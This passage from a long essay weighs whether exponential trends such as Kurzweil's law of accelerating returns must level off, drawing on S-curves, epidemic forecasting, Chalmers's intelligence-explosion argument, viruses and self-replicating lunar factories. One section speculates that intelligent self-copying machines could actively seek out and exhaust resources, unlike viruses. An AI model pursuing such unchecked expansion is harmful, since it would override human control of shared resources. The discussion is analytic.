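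His two forecasts of world population show how much a ceiling depends on the choice of data. An S-curve fitted to the years since 1900 flattens out below 10 billion people. One fitted to the last two thousand years reaches 1.75 trillion, in about the year 2700. Modis puts the uncertainty of the larger figure at up to 75% either way, so the range runs from about 0.4 to 3.1 trillion and comes nowhere near the smaller ceiling. (He also writes that population has reached 23% of the larger ceiling, which cannot be right, since six billion is about a third of 1% of 1.75 trillion. He seems to mean the trillions, because he defends them with another researcher's estimate that the Earth could support a trillion people.)

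Modis reconciles the two forecasts by suggesting that further S-curves may follow the present one. But then the ceiling of a single S-curve is a poor guide to how far population can eventually grow. Kurzweil makes the same argument about computing.

### Counting milestones

Modis also tried to measure the acceleration of change directly, with the 302 historical events that he had merged into 28 milestones. He defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are about equally important, the change each one brings is:

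change = importance / time to the next milestone

Halving the gap between milestones therefore doubles the change. Modis fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of growth along an S-curve. Both fit the past well, and they part company almost at once after 2000:

| Next milestones | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
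| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Change was fastest in the mid-1990s if it follows the S-curve, whereas on the exponential a milestone arrives every six days by 2022 and change becomes infinite less than a year later.

About twenty years after his first forecast, Modis compared the two curves with events in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He writes that the exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 (his 2012 chapter gives 2009 for the first), and that none occurred. The S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, and he suggests it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He takes the result as confirmation that the idea of a Singularity is unwarranted.

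The missing milestones are evidence against a much stronger claim than Kurzweil's. Modis's trend is exponential per milestone rather than per year. Each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so infinitely many milestones would occur before a fixed date. Computing power can double every year or two for decades without ever becoming infinite.

Whether the milestones are missing is also a matter of judgement. A defender of the exponential could nominate the smartphone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models, and the method provides no way to decide whether these rank with the printing press. If historians date the milestone for AI to the early 2020s, it will have come later than the exponential predicts and about ten years before the S-curve's date. So far the S-curve has predicted only that nothing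 of the highest rank would happen before about 2033, which is hard to count as strong evidence for it.

Modis acknowledges that his data are weak. One of his fifteen lists came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was a class assignment that a biology professor posted on the Internet. Only one dated list covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. In an afterthought, he recalls a woman telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years. He grants that fading memory of remote events could by itself produce the whole pattern, in which case neither of his curves would describe history.

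The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) raised a similar doubt in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asking whether Kurzweil had picked the points on his graphs to suit his curves. Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether Lanier really thought that some device of 1901 gave better value than the computers of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can check a machine's speed and price, but there is no comparable measure for milestones.

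### What early data can show

A difficulty remains even when the data have proper units. Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and double every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 1,000,000.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
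| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,700 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 512,000 |

After five years the two technologies are about 3% apart, and the machines on Kurzweil's graph scatter around his line by far more than that. Yet the first technology will grow by a further factor of 32 and the second by a further factor of about 31,000. The difference is obvious by the tenth year, but by then the first technology is halfway to its ceiling and can double only once more.

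Modis's formula p/(1 − p) gives the general rule. If measurements are accurate to 10%, a trend that still looks exponential rules out any ceiling lower than about eleven times the present level, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is twenty times that level or twenty billion times.

A visible slowdown does not settle whether exponential growth is about to end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to Spain's daily Covid-19 figures in *Predictability* (published in *PNAS* as *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*). In the model, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, and only those outside can catch the disease. The data ran to 29 March, about two and a half weeks after schools closed, when the curve was already bending. The fits that matched these figures ranged from an epidemic that flattens out to one that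 keeps growing exponentially at a slower rate. Confinement brought the epidemic to a peak in only 26% of them.

With the middle values of the fit, infections double every 1.7 days before confinement and every 31 days in the long run. The curve bends a great deal in between, but growth is exponential at both ends. About 10% of people remain outside confinement, and the epidemic would shrink only if that share fell below about 5%. The early bend looks much the same whether the epidemic goes on to grow or shrink. Infections actually peaked around 18 April, after Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March.

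Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data from a simulated epidemic that confinement fails to stop. The fit still produced a wide range of possible futures, and confinement worked in 3% of them. Even with real data from three weeks after the peak, their estimates of when Spain would have fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases spanned about three months. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* (2005) found that the final size of an outbreak can be highly uncertain even when the forecaster knows the disease's rates of spread and recovery perfectly.

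Epidemics are an imperfect comparison, because a lockdown can change their growth within days, whereas Kurzweil's figures for computing show a century of growth without a long break. In both cases, though, a trend that still looks exponential may not continue, and it need not end early just because every such trend ends eventually. To say where computing will level off, either side has to know something about what limits its growth.

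### Pauses between S-curves

Kurzweil addresses the ceiling on growth in his 2005 book, where he calls the objection "the criticism from Malthus". The economist Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Kurzweil returns to the rabbits in Australia and adds that their numbers may even fall if people decide to exterminate them as a pest. His other example is a microbe, which multiplies in an animal until the body can no longer support it, the immune system responds or the host dies.

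Kurzweil accepts that information technology faces a comparable limit, but argues that it will come only after the transformations he predicts. He calls the limits "not very limiting" because computing or transmitting one bit takes a tiny amount of matter and energy, so today's machines are nowhere near what physics allows.

In a discussion in *Partisan Review* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein asked Kurzweil why exponential growth would not itself reach a limit. Kurzweil cited the growing order of evolution and the variety of its surroundings, but nobody can measure how much of either is left. His 2005 answer, which pointed to matter and energy, is better because critics can check his figures for them.

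Modis accepts that a new S-curve can take over where an old one stops, but he replies in *There Will Be No Singularity* that slow periods come between successive S-curves. In the 2012 chapter he adds that a slow period tends to last about as long as the fast one before it. The Internet had grown quickly for a decade, so he expected a slow decade to follow. He expected a lull of about twenty years for chips and personal-computer operating systems, with new S-curves beginning around 2030.

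Modis also argues that a chain of S-curves has its own ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves form one large S-curve. They are longest and largest around the middle of that curve, and become shorter and smaller towards its end. Modis uses this pattern to estimate how close a technology is to exhaustion. If its products used to last three times as long as they do now, he considers it about 87% exhausted. He applied the test to Microsoft Windows, whose new versions had been coming out at shorter intervals since Windows XP, and judged that it would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012.

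Kurzweil, by contrast, takes shorter cycles as a sign that progress is speeding up. He is right if each cycle achieves as much as the last, but if the improvements shrink along with the cycles, the technology is running out of room to improve.

In a reply to Modis's chapter in the same volume, Kurzweil wrote that he had never claimed that every exponential trend continues indefinitely. He said that road deaths, AIDS and economic output are not information technologies, and that the number of people online must level off because the population does. He also rejected the number of transistors on a chip as a test, because it applies to only one method of computing. He said that computing power per dollar had already improved by a factor of trillions and could do so again before it reached the limits of physics.

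Kurzweil was wrong to dismiss the idea of one large S-curve around the small ones as irrelevant, because by accepting a physical limit he had accepted that such a curve exists. He and Modis disagree about how high it goes. Modis's examples do not help settle that, because the fixed number of stable elements and the limited land for railways in Italy have no bearing on how far computing can grow.

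The slow periods are a more serious problem for Kurzweil's dates than for his conclusion. Suppose that each S-curve improves computing a thousandfold in twenty years, and that twenty years of standstill follow. Computing then improves a thousandfold every forty years, doubling every four years on average instead of every two. A forecast for 2045 might come true around 2070 or 2080. A pause occurs only if the new method is not ready when the old one stops improving. Transistors were ready in time to replace vacuum tubes, but future replacements may arrive late.

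### How much growth an intelligence explosion needs

Vinge also replied to Modis's chapter. In his view, the critical questions are what level of computing and software is enough to produce superhuman intelligence and whether progress will reach it. How the growth curve behaves beyond that level does not affect either answer.

Chalmers turns this thought into an argument. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

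1. There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each step has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of motivation. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

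None of Chalmers's premises mentions an exponential trend. His case that AI will arrive relies partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. He reasons that people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he distrusted forecasts based on computer hardware because he thought software was the main obstacle. The end of Moore's law would therefore not refute his argument, though it might delay the outcome.

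The step from AI+ to AI++ does involve repeated growth. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He doubts that this holds all the way to infinity, and points out that it doesn't have to. It has to hold only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. If each generation is twice as intelligent as the last, seven are enough. (The figures assume that intelligence has a scale on which "twice" means something. Chalmers shows that a specific ability, such as programming, can take its place in the argument.)

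Growth could still stop too soon if human intelligence is already close to the highest possible. Chalmers considers this and answers that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper limit so recently. People might also be unable to start the process. Kelly observes that a chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but cannot make a mind smarter than its own, and he regards the idea that humans can as an assumption. Chalmers thinks humans probably can, since they already write programs and improve them.

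Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but they total only about 21%. Machines would end up somewhat more intelligent than the people who built them, but far from superintelligent. Chalmers expects the gains to grow instead, because small differences in ability between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design. He compares Alan Turing with an average person, which is suggestive but is not a measurement.

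Chalmers also grants that most feedback loops in nature run down because they exhaust a resource such as energy, but he thinks the foreseeable energy supply is enough for many generations of AI+. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase over human intelligence, as in his example, a ceiling defeats the argument only if it is lower than that. If the ceiling is a thousand times human intelligence, growth will end, as the critics say, but only after producing superintelligent machines.

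## Why viruses have not consumed all living matter

Critics of Kurzweil cite viruses, which have existed for a very long time. A virus multiplies exponentially while hosts are plentiful, yet viruses make up very little of all living matter. So a self-replicator can grow exponentially without consuming everything it could live on, and the critics conclude that the same is true of self-replicating machines.

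The comparison with viruses applies only to the spread of machines, not to the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil's curve from the Big Bang to the Singularity, described in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), tracks whatever is most advanced at each date, so viruses and bacteria that stay simple for a billion years don't contradict it.

Other writers use similar comparisons for different purposes. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI to bacteria, which multiply until they reach the side of the dish, and argues that AI will level off too. Gertz (2020), in *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)*, asks whether alien civilisations would spread like a virus. He reasons that machines that copied themselves endlessly would eventually consume all the useful matter in the Milky Way, and that this has obviously not happened.

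### Eighteen rounds of copying

The objection is persuasive because of how fast viruses could multiply if nothing stopped them. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of every major group of living things, counting only carbon so that differences in water content don't distort the comparison. All life holds about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and viruses hold about 0.2 billion. A common estimate puts the number of virus particles at around 10^31, so each holds about 2 × 10^-17 grams of carbon. It would take about 3 × 10^34 particles to equal the carbon in all living matter.

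Suppose that one particle infects a cell, the cell bursts and releases 100 copies, and every copy does the same:

| Rounds of copying | Particles | Carbon they contain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^10 | 0.2 millionths of a gram |
| 10 | 10^20 | 2 kilograms |
| 15 | 10^30 | 20 million tonnes |
| 17 | 10^34 | 200 billion tonnes |
| 18 | 10^36 | 20 trillion tonnes |

The virus particles would outweigh all living matter by the eighteenth round of infection. Some viruses that infect bacteria burst their host within half an hour in the laboratory, and at half an hour per round, eighteen rounds would take nine hours.

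The total mass of existing viruses is what the descendants of a single particle would reach between the fifteenth and sixteenth rounds. If every particle replicated successfully for two more rounds, the mass of viruses would exceed the total for all life. Viruses have probably been about that close for most of their history, so whatever limits them must act all the time.

Viruses make up about 0.04% of the carbon in living things. Bar-On and colleagues put the uncertainty in the viral figure at a factor of twenty either way, but even the top of that range is less than 1% of the total. Viruses' share is larger by other measures. They outnumber bacteria roughly ten to one. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* gives about 5 × 10^31 million base pairs (the letters of the genetic code) for cellular life. If an average virus carries 50,000 base pairs, which is typical of those that infect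 bacteria, viruses add about 1% to that. Some estimates of biomass leave viruses out or count them separately because, as Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Estimating global biomass* notes, biologists still debate whether they are alive. The objection does not depend on whether they are, since it requires only that viruses copy themselves.

"Consumed" can mean killed or turned into more virus. A virus could kill every cell in the ocean without turning most of the ocean's living matter into virus. A typical ocean bacterium contains about 10 femtograms of carbon (a femtogram is 10^-15 grams), and 100 virus particles contain about 2. If the cell releases 100 particles when it bursts, about a fifth of its carbon leaves as virus. The rest spills into the water, where other microbes eat it.

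### What stops a virus

A virus particle cannot move under its own power. It drifts, or travels in a droplet or an insect, until it touches a suitable cell or falls apart. If each infected cell releases 100 particles, the virus increases only while more than one particle in 100 infects another cell. As hosts die, the remaining ones become harder to reach, so growth stops before all the hosts are gone.

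Immunity has the same effect in animals that survive an infection. Suppose each infected person would pass a disease to three others if nobody were immune. Once two thirds of the population have become immune or died, each case leads to only one more on average, and the epidemic starts to shrink. The standard model of such an epidemic predicts that about 6% of people never catch the disease, even if nobody takes precautions.

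Hosts also evolve resistance to viruses. When a microbiologist adds a virus to a flask of bacteria, most of the cells burst and the cloudy liquid turns clear. By the next day it is often cloudy again, because a few of the billions of bacteria already had a mutation that altered the surface molecule the virus attaches to. These cells survived and multiplied, with all the food to themselves. Many bacteria also have a defence called CRISPR, which stores fragments of viral DNA and cuts up any matching DNA that enters the cell later. Viruses evolve ways round such defences, but each new way works only until the hosts change again.

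Most viruses can infect only a few kinds of host, because a particle has to fit the molecules on a cell's surface and then work with the machinery inside. A virus that infects bacteria, for example, cannot infect an oak tree. Much of the world's living matter would also make a poor host for any virus, because a virus needs a working cell to copy itself. Plants hold about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of living carbon, and Bar-On and colleagues estimate that about 70% of this is in stems and trunks, which are mostly wood with little chemical activity. About 90% of bacterial carbon is deep underground, in cells that take from several months to thousands of years to renew themselves. Together these two stocks make up more than two thirds of all living carbon, so most of the mass in the calculation was never available for rapid copying.

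Virus particles that do not find a host soon break down. Ultraviolet light damages their genes, and enzymes and heat damage their shells. In sunlit seawater, many stop being infectious within hours or days.

Some viruses also go dormant for a time. The virus lambda, which infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*, can insert its DNA into the bacterium's chromosome and stay there for many generations. The cell copies the viral DNA whenever it divides, so the virus increases only as fast as its host. Damage to the cell's DNA can set off the usual burst of copying. Dormancy is an advantage when hosts are rare, because a particle released into water with few bacteria would probably decay before reaching another cell.

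### Viruses in the sea

Most of these checks operate at once in the ocean, where viruses are the most numerous biological objects but make up only about 1% of the biomass. Encyclopédie de l'environnement points out that biomass measures a stock at one moment and is a poor guide to how quickly it renews itself. Its example is phytoplankton, the drifting microbes and algae that live by photosynthesis, which form a small stock with a rapid turnover. Marine viruses also have a small stock and a rapid turnover. By a widely used estimate, they kill about 20% of the ocean's microbes every day. The microbes persist because the survivors divide, and they need to increase by only 25% to replace a loss of 20%.

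Ecologists have a model called "kill the winner" for how viruses and bacteria settle into this balance. A strain of bacteria that becomes common is easy for its virus to reach, so the virus multiplies and cuts the strain back. As the strain becomes rare, most of the particles decay without infecting anything. A simple version takes two equations, with H for the number of host cells in a millilitre of water and P for the number of virus particles:

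dH/dt = μH − φHP

dP/dt = (β − 1)φHP − δP

Here μ is the growth rate of the bacteria, φ measures how readily particles and cells meet, β is the number of particles a bursting cell releases, and δ is the rate at which particles decay. The term φHP counts new infections. Each infection uses up one particle and produces β, for a net gain of β − 1. When neither number is changing, both equations equal zero, which gives:

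H = δ / ((β − 1)φ)

P = μ / φ

The formula for H does not include the bacteria's growth rate, μ, so a strain that grows twice as fast ends up with no more cells, though it has twice as many viruses. Plausible values are 100 for β, 0.5 per day for the decay rate of virus particles, and one millionth of a millilitre per day for φ. With these values, the strain balances at about 5,000 cells per millilitre, in water that might hold a million bacteria of all kinds per millilitre. If μ is 1 per day, the same millilitre also holds a million of the strain's virus particles.

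In practice the numbers swing around these values, and the model leaves out resistance, dormancy and the delay before an infected cell bursts. It also fits some bacteria better than others. SAR11 is the most abundant group of bacteria in the ocean even though many viruses infect it. This may be because the group contains many strains, and different viruses limit each one.

In the model, the virus stops spreading when new hosts become too hard to reach, rather than when it has used up its hosts' carbon. This can happen while almost all the living matter around it is untouched. A critic of Kurzweil who expects growth to stop well short of the available matter can therefore point to viruses as a real example.

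### Myxoma virus in Australia

Kurzweil uses Australia's rabbits as an example of growth that ends. They descend largely from a couple of dozen animals that a landowner released in Victoria in 1859, and by the middle of the twentieth century there were several hundred million. In 1950, government scientists released myxoma virus to control them. The virus causes little more than a lump in the skin of its natural host, a South American rabbit, but it caused the disease myxomatosis in Australia's rabbits, which are a European species. The original strain killed more than 99% of the animals it infected, mostly within two weeks.

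The first releases seemed to fail. Then summer brought mosquitoes, which pick up the virus on their mouthparts when they bite through an infected rabbit's skin, and the disease spread quickly along the river valleys of the south-east. By one often-repeated estimate, the rabbit population fell from about 600 million to 100 million within two years. Someone extending the trend at that point could easily have predicted extinction. Three outbreaks that each reached every rabbit and killed 99% of them would have reduced 600 million rabbits to 600, if none bred in between.

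Instead, the virus became less deadly. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tested strains from the field on laboratory rabbits, whose ancestors had never been exposed to the disease. By the mid-1950s, more than half of the strains were of a middle grade, killing 70% to 95% of these rabbits in about three weeks.

The middle grade did best because of how the virus spreads. A mosquito can pick up the virus only from a live rabbit with plenty of virus in its skin. Suppose, for illustration, that mosquitoes carry a very deadly strain from a sick rabbit to one other rabbit every two days, but the sick rabbit dies after five infectious days. It passes on 2.5 infections. A slower strain that spreads at the same daily rate for 15 days passes on 7.5. A very mild strain might last 20 days but put so little virus into the skin that it infects only one rabbit every five days, or four in total.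 The slower strain displaces both of the others, although it still kills most of the rabbits it infects.

The rabbits also became more resistant. Fenner's group caught young wild rabbits in one district after successive outbreaks and infected them with a standard strain of the virus. The strain killed about 90% of rabbits from stock that had not been through an outbreak, but only about a quarter of those whose ancestors had survived seven. The few rabbits that lived through each outbreak had passed on whatever helped them survive.

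Virulence did not keep falling. Some strains collected in the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits very quickly by causing their immune systems to collapse, which earlier researchers had not seen. As wild rabbits became more resistant, a strain probably had to be more aggressive to keep enough virus in their skin. By the 1990s, rabbits had recovered so much that Australia introduced a second virus against them.

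The case supports the critics in that the virus killed nearly every rabbit it infected and had hundreds of millions within reach, yet did not exterminate them. It is much less reassuring about what happens before the growth stops. The checks on the virus took several years to work, and they depended on the deaths of most of the rabbits in Australia.

### Replicators that took over

In other cases, unlike that of myxoma, nothing stopped the replicator in time. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin through which frogs and other amphibians take in water and salts, and it can stop their hearts. Biologists have linked it to the decline of about 500 species, and they believe about 90 of these are extinct. The checks that saved the rabbits are weak here because the fungus infects many hundreds of species, some of which, such as the American bullfrog, carry it without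 becoming very ill. When a vulnerable species grows rare, the fungus can still reach the last individuals from other hosts, so a strain loses little by killing one species quickly. The trade in live amphibians also carried the fungus to continents where the animals had no resistance.

Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, had a far greater effect without consuming other organisms. They split water for its hydrogen and release the oxygen as waste. For a long time iron in the sea and volcanic gases absorbed this oxygen, but about 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air. It poisoned many of the microbes then alive and later made animals possible. An early ancestor of plants swallowed a cyanobacterium and kept it, and the green parts of plant cells descend from that cyanobacterium. Plants now hold about 80% of all living carbon, so most of the living matter on Earth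 relies on the descendants of a single type of microbe.

Humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon and their livestock about 0.1 billion, against 0.007 billion for all wild mammals, so humans and livestock make up about 96% of the mass of mammals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was before people spread, while the total mass of mammals has quadrupled because of humans and their livestock. The mass of wild land mammals has fallen by about 85%. Mongabay's *Biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018) quotes the oceanographer Paul Falkowski, who called humans "extremely efficient in exploiting natural resources".

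The total mass of plants, and with it roughly the total mass of life, seems to have halved since before civilisation, though Bar-On and colleagues stress that such early figures are hard to estimate. If the halving is about right, humans, who make up one nine-thousandth of the world's living carbon, have removed around 450 billion tonnes of living carbon, mostly by clearing forests. Crops, at about 10 billion tonnes, replace only a small part of the loss.

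A replicator's share of living matter is a poor measure of its effect, which weakens the virus comparison. By the best estimates, viruses outweigh humans about three to one. Speed of copying is also a poor measure. The human population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, a doubling time of about 35 years, while some viruses multiply a hundredfold in half an hour. People changed the biosphere so much because they could farm, burn fuel, carry tools to new places and switch to hunting another animal when one became rare.

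Cyanobacteria, the fungus and humans each found a resource that nothing was defending effectively. Few if any microbes before cyanobacteria could use sunlight to split water. The frogs had no resistance to the fungus, and the large animals of newly settled continents had never met human hunters. Machines that ran on sunlight and built themselves from rock would have the same advantage, since rock does not evolve defences and they would have no competitors in making computers from the Moon's rock. In this respect, the machines in Kurzweil's forecast are more like these exceptions than like viruses.

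### From viruses to machines

Viruses refute the claim that whatever replicates exponentially ends up consuming everything. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) criticises the law of accelerating returns on the ground that exponential growth assumes unlimited resources and energy, and viruses support this criticism. But Kurzweil accepts that resources are limited. To show that the growth of his machines would stop early, a critic would have to show that something will limit them as effectively as hosts, decay and competition limit viruses.

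Some of the checks on viruses would probably apply to machines, and others might not:

| What checks viruses | Would it check self-copying machines? |
|---|---|
| They drift, and hosts become too sparse to reach | Less, if machines can look for materials and travel to them |
| Hosts evolve resistance | Raw materials do not, but people can defend themselves and their property |
| Each virus fits only a few hosts | Less, if machines can switch to other materials |
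| Particles decay | Yes, since machines also wear out |
| A strain that kills too quickly cuts off its own spread | Yes, for as long as machines depend on human industry |

The kill-the-winner model shows how much the first row matters. The number of surviving hosts is δ/((β − 1)φ), so if the replicator becomes ten times better at reaching hosts, which raises φ tenfold, only a tenth as many hosts remain. With the numbers used earlier, 5,000 cells per millilitre become 500. The replicators also become ten times rarer, because they have fewer hosts to live on. A virus has a modest φ because it drifts. An intelligent machine could search for hosts deliberately and might push their number close to zero.

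Viruses can improve only through random mutation and the occasional exchange of genes when two of them infect the same cell. A useful change spreads by copying, one infection at a time. Kurzweil expects machines to share knowledge instantly. If so, one machine that worked out how to use a new ore could pass the method to all the others, including those already built. A virus cannot pass an improvement to particles that have already left the cell.

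Intelligence could also stop growth that blind copying would continue. Gertz points out that human birth rates have fallen sharply with wealth and education, and that computers have become smaller as they have become more powerful. He suggests that any species able to colonise a galaxy may already have overcome its tendency to grow exponentially. This is a reason to think machines might choose not to spread even if they could. Viruses make no choices, so they provide no evidence about whether machines would limit their own spread.

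*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* describes bacteria growing in a dish, but that example alone can't settle when the curve for AI will flatten, which the post acknowledges is the real question. A limit that takes effect only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would, in the post's words, come "a bit too late for us". The post argues for an early limit on five grounds, none of them drawn from bacteria: computing power, algorithms, training data, the slowness of experiments and the unpredictability of the world. It concludes that AI will probably level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge.

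A critic could make a stronger biological argument from life as a whole, which avoids the objection that viruses are a special case because they need hosts. Living things have copied themselves for nearly four billion years, have tried an enormous range of materials and habitats, and include species that make choices. Yet their total carbon is about one ten-billionth of the Earth's mass, and most of the planet is too hot, too dry, too deep or too poor in usable energy for them. Kurzweil could reply that life is tied to liquid water and carbon chemistry, and that machines would not be. The comparison then depends on whether machines can be built from common rock with the energy available there.

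*Where Are the Post-Singularity Replicators* (2011), a blog post, extends the question to the universe. If intelligent species everywhere improve their tools, and the tools eventually become able to copy themselves out of ordinary matter, much of the visible universe should already consist of replicators, but it does not appear to. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that no singularity has happened anywhere, which makes one less likely here. It also lists others: only a small fraction of matter may be suitable, replicators may always be unstable, or humans may be the only toolmakers or among the first.

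The post's argument depends on assuming that the last two are unlikely, but it gives no evidence for this. If thousands of civilisations in our galaxy have reached the human level, the absence of their machines suggests that something regularly prevents machines from spreading. If none have, we should expect to see an untouched galaxy, however well self-copying machines might work.

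## Whether machines can copy themselves

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that nanobots will have to replicate themselves for intelligence to expand quickly beyond the Earth. Matter can copy itself from the raw materials around it, as bacteria do, but nobody has yet built a machine that does the same.

### Von Neumann's constructor

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, collects the usual arguments that a machine could never copy itself. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars could build an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, and since the description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

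In the late 1940s John von Neumann found a way round the regress. His machine has four parts:

- a builder, which can make any machine that it has a description of
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it
- a controller, which operates the other two in the right order
- a description of the builder, the copier and the controller

The controller first gives the description to the builder, which follows it to make a new builder, copier and controller. The controller then gives the same description to the copier, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the new machine on. So the machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it whatever it contains.

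Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and copies the DNA letter by letter before it divides. Von Neumann devised his scheme several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The description can also include something extra, such as a machine for making solar panels, and every later generation will then make solar panels as well as copies. Any change to the description also passes to all descendants. But Freitas and Gilbreath note that von Neumann largely did not address whether a line of such machines would improve over time.

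Von Neumann worked on two versions of a self-copying machine. In the first, the machine moves about among spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against its tape, and either adds it to the growing copy or throws it back. This version was informal, and von Neumann wanted a proof. At Ulam's suggestion, he replaced the machine with a pattern on an infinite grid, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He could then prove that a pattern on this grid can build a copy of itself.

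The proof settles whether machines can copy themselves in principle, but it leaves the engineering question open because it assumes that the parts are supplied. Von Neumann pointed out that self-copying becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. In 2005 engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four cubes that stacked more cubes into a copy of itself within a few minutes. People supplied the cubes, each with its own motor and electronics, so the robot was closer to the fuse example than to a bacterium, which makes its own parts.

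### Closure and the lunar factory

The Cornell robot lacked closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-replicating system can supply for itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reduce closure to whether a system's output at least equals what it takes to build the system.

The NASA team studied closure by designing a factory for the Moon. In the design, a 100-ton "seed" lands and unpacks itself. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the edge. Inside, one section extracts chemical elements from the soil, another turns them into parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells supplies the power. The factory can enlarge itself, make other products or build new seeds.

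Freitas and Merkle explain that the study assumed the seed's mass of 100 tons and its replication time of one year, though people often quote both figures as results. The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much and partly because earlier studies had used similar figures. It chose one year for similar reasons, and then calculated that the seed would need 1.7 megawatts of power.

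Replication can greatly shorten a large manufacturing project. An earlier working group had considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from a 100-ton starting payload. Freitas and Merkle report that a plant that did not replicate would take 6,000 years. If the plant and its copies each replicated once a year, and did nothing else for the first ten years, there would be 1,024 plants, and they would finish the job in six more years.

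To check a design for closure, the NASA team asked eleven questions about it, such as whether the factory can machine all its own parts, extract all its own materials and repair all its own equipment. For each task, the team asked whether the factory can do it at all, do enough of it and do it fast enough. If an answer is no, the designer usually has to add a machine. The factory must then be able to make that machine too, so the designer has to ask the questions again.

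Chemistry causes much of the trouble. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate how many kilograms of soil the factory has to process for each kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the share of an element in the product, I is its share in the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant extracts, assumed to be 93%. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil of the lunar plains, so a machine that is 30% aluminium needs about 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a machine that is just 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine.

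The element that is hardest to get sets the figure for the whole factory:

| Materials the factory uses | Elements | Soil per kilogram of product at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The mix that US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average human consumption, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A simplified design for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

A factory that had to extract all 84 elements would take roughly 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. In all three cases, however, the factory needs only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to pass 90% closure. Nearly all the digging is for the last few per cent, so Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that it may be cheaper to make 90% to 95% of the factory on the Moon and import the rest from Earth, just as people get from food the vitamins their bodies cannot make.

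They conclude that full closure is possible in principle but that partial closure is more practical in the near term. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), a later plan, also starts with partial closure. It estimates that 12 tons of equipment, landed over about 20 years, could start a lunar industry that could not make everything it needs at first but would gradually become able to. People on Earth would operate the robots until the robots could work alone. The plan's simple model puts the industry's mass at the end of this period anywhere from 156 to 40,000 tons, which suggests how uncertain such estimates are.

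### Why 96% is not nearly enough

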